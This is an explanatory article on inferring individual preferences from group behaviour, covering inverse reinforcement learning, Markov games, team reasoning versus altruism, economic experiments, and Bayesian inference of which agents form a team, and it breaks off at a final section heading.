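# Inferring Preferences from Group Behaviour When Goals Are Shared

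## From one person's choices to a group's

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent, such as a person, an animal or a machine, wants from what it does. It takes a *demonstration*, a record of situations and the actions the agent took in them, and produces a *reward function*, which assigns each situation or action a number for how much the agent values it. Ng and Russell first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists had long done something similar under the name of revealed preference, inferring buyers' tastes from their purchases. Biologists now use IRL to study animal behaviour, and engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe.

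Most of this work concerns a single agent acting for itself, but people do many things together. Couples agree on a dinner, crews sail a boat, and colleagues finish a report that none of them would have written alone. In these cases, the record shows what the group did, and it is far from obvious how much that reveals about any one member's values. Studying that question requires some theory of how one agent chooses over time and some game theory.

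### One agent

The usual setting for IRL is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of *states* (the situations the agent can be in), *actions*, and a rule for how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. A *policy* describes the agent's behaviour by giving the probability of each action in each state. The agent receives rewards step by step, and a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 now. The *value* of an action in a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward the agent can expect afterwards if it acts well.

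Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. IRL goes the other way, and for that it needs an assumption about how reward leads to action. The simplest is that the agent always takes the best action. Real agents slip, so many methods use a noisy rule instead, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value):

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

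Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to choosing the best action every time. At β = 1, an agent facing two options picks the better one with probability 0.73 if it is worth 1 more than the other, and with probability 0.88 if it is worth 2 more. Only the difference in value matters, so options worth 102 and 100 produce the same behaviour as options worth 2 and 0.

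To infer a reward function, the researcher guesses one, computes the value of every action under it, turns the values into probabilities, and checks how probable the guess makes the recorded actions. The researcher then adjusts the guess to make that probability as high as possible. A Bayesian researcher instead starts with a range of plausible reward functions and reweights them by the same probabilities. More demonstrations improve the estimate, up to a point. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) studied a rule similar to the noisy one, in which the agent earns a small bonus for keeping its behaviour random. They proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. However, their measure of error counts mistakes only to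 the extent that behaviour is sensitive to them, and more data cannot correct mistakes that leave behaviour unchanged.

The noisy rule is also only a rough account of people. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list systematic human errors: people weigh losses more heavily than gains, misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The effect of a wrong assumption about behaviour depends on which assumption is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a researcher who assumes the wrong β still recovers a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. But being slightly wrong about the discount factor, or about how actions change the state, can lead to a reward function that is badly wrong.

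### Why even one agent's reward is not unique

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it fits any behaviour if we assume only that the agent acts optimally. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as the trivial case of a general problem, which Ng and Russell had called degeneracy, that many reward functions fit one policy. The noisy rule excludes the zero reward, since an agent that valued nothing would choose at random, but many reward functions can still fit the same policy.

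Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the kind of change that survives. Researchers call it *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the agent leaves and s′ the state it enters. In words, the agent receives the discounted potential of each state it enters and pays back the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole course of action these payments cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, and no action can change where the agent started.

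Suppose a person at home can walk to a café. Let γ = 0.9, and give home a potential of 0 and the café a potential of 10. Walking there now adds 9 to the person's reward, each further step at the café subtracts 1, and leaving subtracts 10. Someone who goes and stays gains 9 and then loses 1 per step forever, which is a discounted loss of 9. Someone who goes and leaves at the next step gains 9 and loses 0.9 × 10 = 9. Someone who stays at home gains and loses nothing. The extra rewards sum to zero on every path, so a person who loves arriving at the café, finds it slightly dull and hates leaving behaves exactly like a person with none of these feelings.

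In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) make the same point in economic terms. They imagine a firm deciding whether to enter a market, where a subsidy raises the payoff of every option in a given state by the same amount. If the firm's expectations about the future already include the subsidy, its choices do not change, so an economist who observes only those choices cannot detect the subsidy.

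Shaping does not affect the noisy rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the rule depends only on differences between those values. Skalse and Abate proved that if β, γ and the way the environment works are known, two reward functions produce the same noisy policy only when they differ by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. This ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because all the candidate reward functions rank policies alike. Skalse and Abate also showed that if the discount factor or the effects of actions change, these candidates can lead to quite different behaviour.

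For a member of a group, the environment includes the other members.

### Several agents at once

The *Markov game* extends the decision process to several agents. They share a state and all act at once, and their joint action determines what happens next. Each agent has its own reward function. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this model for people who may care about each other. Their formulation shows that adding agents makes the effect of each agent's action on the state depend on what the others are likely to do. If the others change their policies, the agent's environment changes too, even if nothing physical has changed.

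An agent's *best response* is the policy that serves it best, given the other agents' policies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, express this using *regret*, the amount a player could gain by switching policy while the other player's policy stays fixed. At a Nash equilibrium every player's regret is zero, and otherwise the largest regret measures how far the players are from equilibrium. Potential shaping carries over to this setting. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that shaping each player's reward leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged.

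The noisy rule works as before, except that a player who does not know exactly what the others will do applies it to the value of each option averaged over their possible actions. Suppose opening on Sunday is worth 2 to a shopkeeper if the rival across the street stays shut and −1 if the rival opens, while staying shut is worth 0. If the rival opens half the time, opening is worth 0.5 on average, and at β = 1 the shopkeeper opens with probability 0.62. A shopkeeper who ignored the rival, and to whom Sunday trade was always worth 0.5, would open just as often, so we could not distinguish the two even with a long record. Their behaviour would differ only if the rival changed habits. If the rival started opening every Sunday, the first shopkeeper's probability of opening would drop to 0.27, while the second's would stay at 0.62.

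When every player responds noisily to the others in this way, and each is right about how the others behave, they are in a *quantal response equilibrium*. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the idea and proved that such an equilibrium always exists. It also showed that, with the exponential rule above, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears. The idea is useful for inference because noisy players take every action sometimes, and how often they take each one gives information about how much better one action is than another. Perfect players in a Nash equilibrium may leave most actions unused.

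Villin and Dimitrakakis go further and treat the quantal response equilibrium as unique for a given set of rewards, so that an observer would not have to work out which of several equilibria the players are in. But the equilibrium is not unique in general. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet at a park with two gates, neither can reach the other by phone, and each gains 4 if they pick the same gate and nothing otherwise. At β = 1, these same rewards allow three equilibria with different behaviour. Both friends may favour the north gate, each going there 98% of the time, both may favour the south gate to the same degree, or each may pick a gate at random.

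### Three models of a shared goal

The simplest model of a shared goal is a *joint reward*, a single reward function that every member maximises. In a Markov game, this means that all the players have the same reward function. The two friends at the park fit this description, and so does a rowing crew that cares only about its time. A researcher who adopts this model can infer the group's goal much as IRL infers an individual's. However, the model does not represent the members' individual values, so it cannot be used to recover them.

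A second model keeps the members' separate values and adds them up with weights. These weights can belong to the group or to each member, and the difference matters for inference. If they belong to the group, a group of two maximises w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the members' *individual rewards* (economists call the weights Pareto weights when the group wastes nothing). In the model of Villin and Dimitrakakis, each member has its own weight, called its *altruism level*. The member acts on an *effective reward*, which is its individual reward plus its altruism level times the average individual reward of the others. A member with an altruism level of zero is selfish, and one with a negative level will give up some of its own reward to make the others do worse. In a group of two, if both have an altruism level of 1, both act on r₁ + r₂, which is a joint reward. In a group of n, the level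 must be n − 1 for this to happen, because each member weighs the average of the others' rewards and not their total. If everyone's level is −1, the effective rewards always add up to zero, so when one member's effective reward rises, the total for the rest falls by the same amount.

Weighted sums of either kind require the assumption that different people's values are on a common scale. Doubling all of B's values and halving their weight leaves the sum unchanged, so an observer cannot tell from the group's behaviour whether B has strong feelings and little influence or milder feelings and more influence.

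*Joint planning* describes how a group decides, and it is compatible with either account of what the group values. The members choose as if one planner were picking the best combination of actions for the whole team. In *team reasoning*, each member does this planning in their own head. They ask "what should we do?", work out the best combination, and do their part in it, whereas an ordinary player would ask "what should I do, given what the others will do?". Philosophers and economists who defend team reasoning think it explains cooperation that best responses do not.

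The two ways of deciding can produce different behaviour. If a single noisy planner with β = 1 chooses gates for both friends at the park, they end up at the same gate 98% of the time and, over many visits, use the north and south gates equally. Two friends who decide separately, each with their own noise, cannot produce that pattern. If each goes north half the time, they meet on only half of their visits. They can meet on 96% of visits, but only by settling on one gate and hardly ever using the other. An observer who sees them use both gates equally and nearly always meet therefore has good evidence that something is coordinating them, though it might be a phone call or the weather rather than the way they reason.

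### A couple chooses a restaurant

For example, a couple, A and B, are choosing between Thai and Italian food. They add up their values with equal weights and choose as one noisy agent with β = 1. A values Thai at 3 and Italian at 0, while B values Thai at 0 and Italian at 1. The totals are 3 for Thai and 1 for Italian, so the couple pick Thai with probability exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1)) = 0.88. In a second couple, each partner values Thai 1 point more than Italian. The totals again differ by 2, so the probability is again 0.88.

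| | A's value for Thai minus Italian | B's value for Thai minus Italian | Thai when they eat together | Thai when A eats alone | Thai when B eats alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First couple | 3 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Second couple | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Observing a thousand shared dinners would give a very precise estimate of the 0.88 but still wouldn't show which couple is which, because the dinners determine only β times the difference in the totals. Potential shaping doesn't cause this ambiguity, since a single dinner has no future rewards to trade against present ones. The ambiguity remains even though the observer here knows β and the weights. An observer who didn't know them would have more couples to consider, including one in which B detests Thai food but has no say.

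The ambiguity also has consequences that shaping does not have in an unchanged environment. Both explanations predict the couple's next dinner together equally well, but they give different predictions for what B will order alone. If a food-delivery assistant learned from the first couple's joint orders and, having no other information, divided the difference evenly between the two partners, it would predict that B chooses Thai on 73% of evenings alone, when the true figure is 27%.

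This is why the problem matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Several of the field's main methods learn those values from what people do or choose, and people often act as members of households, teams and firms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the usual practice of aligning a system with a person's inferred reward function treats preferences as asocial, as if they did not depend on the people around that person. In the example, however, B's preferences are stable, and the assistant gets them wrong because it treated a decision two people made together as evidence about each of them separately.

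## Choosing as a team in simple games

Unlike the couple choosing a restaurant, the two players in the game of Hi-Lo want exactly the same thing, but standard game theory still cannot explain their choices.

Two players who cannot communicate each pick High or Low. Each gets 2 if both pick High, 1 if both pick Low, and 0 if their choices differ. Almost everyone picks High. (High, High) is a Nash equilibrium, but so is (Low, Low), because in either case a player who switched alone would get 0.

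*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) explains why game theory does not support the seemingly obvious claim that rational players would ignore (Low, Low). A player has a reason to pick High only if the other player is likely to pick it. The same is true of the other player, so each player's reason depends on what the other is likely to do. This reasoning is circular, and it could support Low in the same way.

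(Low, Low) remains an equilibrium of Hi-Lo even if the players are altruistic. Suppose each player adds λ times the other's payoff to their own, where λ is their level of altruism. The two payoffs are always equal in Hi-Lo, so this only multiplies every payoff by 1 + λ. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, make the same point with a player who gives 60% of the weight to their own payoff and 40% to the other's. An observer who uses the noisy choice rule therefore cannot estimate altruism from Hi-Lo, because multiplying every payoff by 1 + λ changes behaviour in the same way as multiplying β by 1 + λ.

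### Two explanations of High

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued that people solve Hi-Lo by team reasoning. Of the four combinations of choices, (High, High) is best for the pair, so each player picks High. This avoids the circular reasoning because a pair that chooses as one agent doesn't need to predict itself, and (Low, Low) is just a worse option. Cognitive scientists have also turned this kind of joint planning into an algorithm. Team reasoning requires each player to know that the other is reasoning the same way, and it doesn't determine a choice when two combinations tie for best, as with the two gates at the park.

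*Cognitive hierarchy theory* offers a less radical explanation, in which people reason as individuals but only to a limited depth. A Level-0 player picks at random. A Level-1 player assumes the partner is at Level 0. High is then worth ½ × 2 = 1 on average and Low is worth ½ × 1 = ½, so the player picks High. A Level-2 player expects a Level-1 partner to pick High and does the same, as do players at higher levels.

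Gold and Colman object that this is not rational play, since a Level-1 player assumes the partner is equally likely to pick High or Low, when in fact the partner also reasons. The objection is good if the aim is to say what rational players should do, but weaker if the aim is to describe what people do. Gold and Colman themselves report that experiments have found Level 1 to be the most common depth of reasoning. Noise alone can also favour High. At β = 1, Hi-Lo has only one quantal response equilibrium, in which both players pick High about 80% of the time. At β = 5, there is also one in which both pick Low more than 99% of the time. A long record of people picking High is therefore weak evidence that any of them are thinking as a team.

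The two explanations predict different choices in other games. Suppose there are four options, and the players get paid only if they pick the same one. Three options pay 10 each, with nothing to tell them apart, and the fourth pays 9. A Level-1 player compares 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 with 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 and picks one of the 10s. Two team reasoners notice that if they both aim for a 10, they will match only a third of the time, for an average of 3.33, so they pick the 9 and always match.

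### Cooperation that looks like altruism

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' interests partly conflict. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Many people cooperate anyway, even when they play only once.

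Altruism can explain this. If the partner cooperates, a player with altruism level λ values cooperating at 3 + 3λ and defecting at 5, so they cooperate if λ is at least 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting 1 + λ, so λ only needs to be at least 1/4.

A team reasoner can have an altruism level of zero and still cooperate. Suppose the pair's goal is to maximise its total payoff, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. The team reasoner sees that mutual cooperation is best for the pair and does their part. In this game they behave like someone with an altruism level of 1, but they pursue the total only while thinking as a member of the pair. If asked to divide money with a stranger whom they don't see as a teammate, the same person might keep all of it.

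An observer who assumes individual best responses can therefore infer altruism that people don't have. Suppose that in a large population, 90% of people cooperate in one-off games with strangers. Against a partner who cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 3.1λ − 1.9 more than defecting. At β = 1, a player cooperates 90% of the time when that difference is about 2.2, which makes λ about 1.3. The observer would conclude that these people care more about a stranger's payoff than about their own. But a population with no altruism would behave the same way if 90% of its members thought as a team. Researchers who estimate altruism levels from behaviour, as Villin and Dimitrakakis do, assume that each member chooses individually.

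Gold and Colman claim that team reasoning is necessary here even for altruists, because giving equal weight to both payoffs turns the dilemma into Hi-Lo. That is wrong for these payoffs, because at λ = 1 cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Their claim is closer to the truth when mutual defection pays the pair more than one-sided cooperation. If the payoffs were 5, 4, 3 and 0, the pair would get 8 from mutual cooperation, 6 from mutual defection and 5 from one-sided cooperation. Two players with λ = 1 would again face two equilibria, and altruism wouldn't be enough to choose between them.

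### What the team is trying to achieve

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about the team's goal and about what a team reasoner does when their partner may not be one. Gold (2014) compares their views in *Team reasoning and cooperation*.

For Bacharach, thinking as a team is a matter of how a person happens to see the situation. Each player sees it as a problem for "us" with probability ω, and otherwise plays as an individual and defects. A player who does see it that way chooses whatever gives the team the best result on average, allowing for the chance that the partner doesn't. Write u_C for the team's payoff when both cooperate, u_F when only one does, and u_D when both defect. If team reasoners cooperate, the team can expect

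ω²u_C + 2ω(1 − ω)u_F + (1 − ω)²u_D

and if they defect, it gets u_D for certain. When the team's payoff is the total, the three values are 6, 5 and 2, and cooperating is better at every ω above zero. Even a player who was sure that the partner would defect would cooperate, since a total of 5 is better than a total of 2.

Bacharach did not require the team's payoff to be the total, and the answer changes if it isn't. If the team cares only about its worse-off member, the three values are 3, 0 and 1, and cooperating is better only if ω is above ½. Two players who trusted each other would cooperate under either goal, so an observer could not tell from their cooperation which goal they shared. Under a weaker principle, an outcome is better for the team if it is better for some members and worse for none. Gold points out that this principle avoids the need for a common scale but does not rank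 one-sided cooperation against mutual defection.

Sugden thinks team reasoning should benefit everyone who takes part. In his theory, a player joins in only with good reason to believe that the other will too, and the team never aims at an outcome that leaves a member worse off than they could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. The team can therefore aim at mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, but not at an outcome where only one player cooperates, since that player would get 0.

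These differences show up in how players treat a partner whose choice they can predict:

| Player | Partner sure to cooperate | Partner sure to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (λ = 0) | Defects | Defects |
| Mild altruist (λ = 0.5) | Defects | Cooperates |
| Strong altruist (λ = 0.8) | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Bacharach's team reasoner, maximising the total | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Sugden's team reasoner | Cooperates, if the partner is also team reasoning | Defects |

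No fixed altruism level λ in this game makes a player cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, because any λ high enough to make the player cooperate with a cooperator also makes them cooperate with a defector. A researcher who observes this pattern can rule out simple altruism, but not a wish for fairness, which could also produce it. Bacharach's team reasoner and a strong altruist act alike whether the other player cooperates or defects, so a researcher would need a different game to tell them apart.

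Sugden's later work makes team reasoning even harder to detect. Gold and Colman note that he came to accept any convention that leaves everyone better off than they could guarantee alone, even if a better convention exists. By that definition, two people who always pick Low in Hi-Lo may also be team reasoning.

### Whether the members must share the team's goal

When two people paint a house together, the pair has a goal, and it seems natural to infer that each painter has it too. The philosopher Michael Bratman built his account of shared goals on this idea in *Shared Intention* (1993). Two people intend to paint the house together if each intends that they paint it, each intends this to happen through both of their intentions and through detailed plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Their plans do not fit together if one insists on red and the other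 on blue. Each element of the account is a personal intention or a relation between personal intentions, so the group's goal reduces to facts about its members.

Even on this view, painting together reveals little about what the painters value. Bratman allows that one of them may want a new colour while the other wants to get rid of the mildew. An observer could tell these reasons apart only if one goal were met without the other, such as if the paint ran out after the walls were clean.

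The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that the reduction fails. In *Walking Together* (1990), she considers two people out on a walk. If one turns off without a word, the other is entitled to object, but would not be if the two merely intended to walk side by side. Gilbert thinks the walkers have made a *joint commitment*. Each has openly expressed readiness to be bound with the other to act as a single body would, and neither can cancel the commitment alone.

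A joint commitment can outlast the personal intentions that went with it. In *Shared Intention and Personal Intentions* (2009), Gilbert describes two people who have agreed to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, each decides to go only halfway but hasn't yet told the other. Gilbert thinks that if someone asks where they are going, they can truthfully answer that they intend to hike to the top, although neither personally intends to.

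Bratman accepts that people who act together usually owe each other something, but he attributes this to ordinary morality. Someone who deliberately leads another person to rely on them should not let that person down, whether or not the two are acting together. He would deny that the hikers still share an intention once both have given up on the summit. Whichever philosopher is right, the case is a problem for inference, because for the first half of the climb the hikers behave exactly like two people who want to reach the top. An observer who attributed that goal to each of them would be wrong about both.

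### Commitment and preference

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a more general doubt about inferring preferences from choices. He distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. You act from sympathy when someone else's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping them also serves your own welfare. You act from commitment when their suffering doesn't make you feel worse, but you think it is wrong and act to stop it. Commitment can lead people to choose an option they expect to be worse for them than another available one. Sen thought much of it was directed at groups such as families, communities and social classes.

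Sen tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second boy asks which he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that this is the one he has. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he should be content. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment and wanted the large apple all along. If he had chosen first, an observer would have recorded a preference for the small apple.

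Sen concluded that commitment breaks the link between choice and preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman disagrees. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he argues that economists should use "preference" to mean a person's ranking of the options after counting everything that matters to that person, including manners and loyalty as well as taste. In this sense, the boy who would take the small apple prefers to take it, and commitment instead breaks the link between preference and the person's own welfare.

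Hausman's usage is tidier and suits anyone who mainly wants to predict choices, but it doesn't make individual rewards easier to recover. If the preferences behind a choice include a person's duties to a group, a method that infers those preferences still has to separate the duties from what the person values for themselves. The options also need careful description, since the boy ranks taking the large apple differently from being left the large apple.

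Hausman's approach has a limit in Hi-Lo. He can say that someone who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the partner, all things considered, and so was never in a prisoner's dilemma. But in Hi-Lo both players already rank (High, High) first, and (Low, Low) is still an equilibrium when their rankings of the outcomes are complete. If team reasoning explains why they choose High, it does so by changing how they get from their preferences to a choice.

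### Experiments with money

Colman and colleagues tested team reasoning on 81 people, mostly students, and paid them according to one of their games, drawn at random. In the first experiment, each game came with a short story, and each player chose among five ways of allotting money to themselves and an unknown partner. A player earned what they allotted to themselves plus what the partner allotted to them. One option gave the chooser the most, so it was the equilibrium choice. Another gave the pair the most.

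The researchers made two of the stories about collecting money for a cause, to encourage collective thinking, and the other two about gambling, to encourage individual thinking. The table adds the altruism level at which the collective option becomes better than the equilibrium option.

| Story | Equilibrium option (self, partner) | Collective option (self, partner) | Altruism level needed | Chose equilibrium option | Chose collective option |
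|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity collection | £6, £4 | £5, £6 | 1/2 | 35% | 59% |
| Campaign against a crop site | £6, £3 | £4, £6 | 2/3 | 36% | 49% |
| Prize draw | £6, £2 | £5, £6 | 1/4 | 54% | 23% |
| Poker | £5, £2 | £4, £5 | 1/3 | 59% | 22% |

The same 81 people chose the collective option much less often in the prize draw than in either of the collecting stories, even though it required the least altruism in the prize draw. If each player had a fixed altruism level, the option should have been most popular there. A method that estimated a single altruism level per person would have missed the story's effect on their choices.

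It is less clear that the story made them reason as a team. In *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, a comment on the study, Sugden argued that these games cannot separate team reasoning from a *prosocial* orientation, which means wanting both players to do well. Each choice adds a fixed amount to each player's earnings whatever the partner does, so the players have nothing to coordinate, and a prosocial individual would choose the same way as a team reasoner.

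The second experiment used five abstract games with three options each and no story. In every game, the equilibrium gave both players less than the collective outcome, which was not an equilibrium. Between 53% and 57% of players chose the collective option in four of the games, and 86% chose it in the other. In three of the five games, clearly more players chose the collective option than the equilibrium option.

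In the game where 86% of players chose the collective option, that option is also the best response to a random partner, so a Level-1 player would choose it too. Three of the other games provide a better test, because no depth of reasoning that starts from a random partner leads to the collective option. In these games, 53%, 57% and 54% of players still chose it, which limited depth of reasoning cannot explain. Altruism can explain these choices. More than three quarters of the players who chose the collective option in each game expected their partner to do the same, and an altruism level of 1/3 is enough to make it the best response for someone with that expectation in these three games.

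Sugden himself thought that some players were team reasoners and others followed cognitive hierarchy theory. The results of one game fit this well, since 53% chose the collective option and 32% chose the best response to a random partner.

Critics suggested another explanation, that people expect others to choose as they do. Someone with this expectation compares only the outcomes in which both players choose alike, and the best of those is the one that is best for the team. Colman, Pulford and Rose replied in *Team reasoning and collective rationality* (2008) that this explanation fails in simple games where the team's best outcome requires the players to choose differently.

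*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) used coordination games to test team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory. Some participants picked an option, others guessed what the pickers had picked, and others tried to match a partner. Cognitive hierarchy theory predicts that participants trying to match will favour the options that pickers like or that guessers expect them to like. Team reasoners should instead look for a rule that would work well if both players followed it, such as choosing the odd one out, even if few people would pick that option for its own sake. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and a second supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so the researchers concluded that the way people reason depends on the context.

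Bardsley and Ule (2017) designed new games in *Focal points revisited* to separate team reasoning from best responses to a partner who chooses at random, and Gold and Colman count the results as evidence for team reasoning. Together, these experiments make it hard to believe that everyone reasons individually or that everyone reasons as a team. Inferring preferences therefore also requires estimating how people reason, which may change from one game to the next even for the same person.

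### Experiments with effort

A different kind of experiment measures what people try to minimise when they work together. In *Rationality in Joint Action* (Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2019), 12 pairs of strangers moved a ball across a touch screen lying flat between them. One player dragged the ball to either of two gaps in a wall, and the other took it from there to the goal. Barriers on each side made some routes longer, so the first player's choice of gap determined how far each of them had to move. The players were not allowed to communicate.

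When the first player could shorten the pair's total path by taking a longer path themselves, they did so 97% of the time. When they could shorten it by taking the shorter path and leaving their partner the longer one, they did so 85% of the time. The researchers call minimizing the pair's combined effort *coefficiency*. In both cases, selfish players would have taken the shorter path, and players who cared only about helping would have taken the longer one.

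In layouts where the total was the same either way, first players took the longer path themselves 79% of the time. People who did the whole task alone tended to do the opposite, using the nearer gap in 67% of these layouts. This suggests that first players did not ignore the partner and plan the route as if they would travel all of it. The main result also held when the same player made every choice, so it doesn't depend on expecting the partner to return the favour.

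If path length is a fair measure of effort, these choices show that first players gave the partner's effort a weight close to 1. They accepted extra effort when it saved the partner more, so the weight was not far below 1. They usually refused when it saved the partner less, so the weight was not far above 1 either, and the ties suggest that it was slightly more than 1. But the choices fit both an individual with an altruism level of about 1 and a team reasoner who minimises total effort and breaks ties in the partner's favour. The second player has no choice of route, so the first has nothing to coordinate and no need to ask what "we" should do.

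*Computing Joint Action Costs* (Török, Stanciu and colleagues, 2021) reported a later series of experiments that supported the view that partners minimise the sum of their individual costs. In a doctoral thesis, Török (2021) also tested a version of the task with a real coordination problem. Online participants had to choose the same object as a remote partner, without communicating or learning what the partner had chosen. This is close to Hi-Lo, with effort in place of money. Joint efficiency had only a moderate effect, and some participants used it to find a match while others did not.

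## Working out which hunters are a team

In the experiments with money and effort, both the players and the researchers knew who the partners were, but observers often don't. Someone watching three people fishing from a pier can be fairly sure that each wants fish without knowing which of them came together.

*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) treats this as an inference problem that reverses the usual one in IRL. The observer knows every agent's reward function, watches how the agents move, and infers who is planning with whom. With two agents, the observer only has to decide whether they are cooperating, but with three, A may also work with B to beat C.

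### Building a plan for a group

The model is a Markov game with three operations for working out how the agents in it will act.

*Best response* applies to a game with a single player, who takes the highest-value action, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

*Joint planning* treats a team as one agent that controls all the members. The value of a combination of actions a_J for team J in state s is

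Q_J(s, a_J) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_J) × [ Σ R_j(s, a_j, s′) + γ max Q_J(s′, a′_J) ]

where the first sum runs over the possible next states s′, T is the probability of reaching each one, and the second sum runs over the members j. The team's joint reward is therefore the unweighted sum of its members' rewards. Each member then does its own part, as in team reasoning.

*Replacement* takes a game and a policy for some of its players, and returns a smaller game in which those players are part of the environment. If A assumes how B and C will move in every situation, their moves still affect what happens next, but A doesn't have to treat them as choices.

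The operations can be nested. Suppose that B and C cooperate and A responds to them. In symbols, with G for the full game, A's policy is

BR( REPLACE( G, JP( REPLACE( G, π⁰_A ) ) ) )

which reads from the inside out. The innermost step replaces A with π⁰_A, a simple policy that ignores the other players, such as moving at random. That leaves a game for B and C, who plan jointly. The next step puts their joint plan into the full game as part of the environment, and A chooses its best response. Shum and colleagues call such structures *composable team hierarchies*. Cognitive hierarchy theory is the special case that never uses joint planning, and full cooperation is joint planning applied to the whole game at once.

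Like team reasoning, joint planning doesn't settle ties such as the one between the two gates at the park. Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) dealt with this problem in an earlier two-player model, in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*. In their games, two people moved across a grid towards goals worth 10 points and lost 1 point per move. The imagined planner maximised wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the players' rewards and w is the first player's Pareto weight. In one game, one player had to walk around the other, earning 7 points while the other earned 9. With equal weights, it makes no difference who takes the detour. With w = 0.4, and ignoring discounting, the planner's weighted total is 0.4 points higher if the first player takes it. At the paper's β of 4, the planner would choose this option 83% of the time.

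After each round, the players in the model infer which weight w best explains who gave way and use it in the next round. A pair can therefore settle into a custom, and a player who holds out for the shorter route can end up with a lasting advantage. For ties that no weight can break, the players tend to repeat whatever worked before.

The model also infers whether each player is planning jointly or competing. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested it on about 50 pairs of people in each of four games, with 30 rounds per pair. Its round-by-round predictions of how often both players in a pair would reach a goal correlated at 0.96 or 0.97 with what the pairs did. In the two games that were social dilemmas, where a player could gain by competing, versions of the model that could only compete or only cooperate had correlations of 0.45 or less.

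### From moves to teams

To infer the team structure, the observer starts with a probability for each hierarchy H and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(H | moves) ∝ P(H) × Π P(a_t | s_t, H)

The product runs over an agent's moves so far, and the noisy choice rule gives the probability of each move under H.

Suppose hunter A stands in a corridor, three steps from a stag and two steps from a hare in the other direction. The hare is worth 1 to whoever catches it. The stag is worth 20 in total, but two hunters must catch it together. The stag is cornered, and hunter B will be in place when A arrives and will wait if necessary. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Suppose also that the observer considers only two possibilities, that A is planning jointly with B or that A is hunting alone.

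If A is planning with B, a step towards the stag is worth 20 × 0.9² = 16.2 to the team. A step away from it is still worth 13.1, because A can turn back. If A is hunting alone, a step towards the hare is worth 0.9 and a step away from it 0.73. The table covers two steps by A towards the stag and then one step back.

| A's move | Probability if planning with B | Probability if hunting alone | Belief that A and B are a team |
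|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.50 |
| Towards the stag | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Towards the stag | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Towards the hare | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

One step away from the stag counts more against a hunter being on the team than two steps towards it count in favour. A lone hunter has so little at stake that at β = 1 it moves almost at random, so it will often drift towards the stag. A team member has a lot to lose by turning back and rarely does.

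### Nine short hunts

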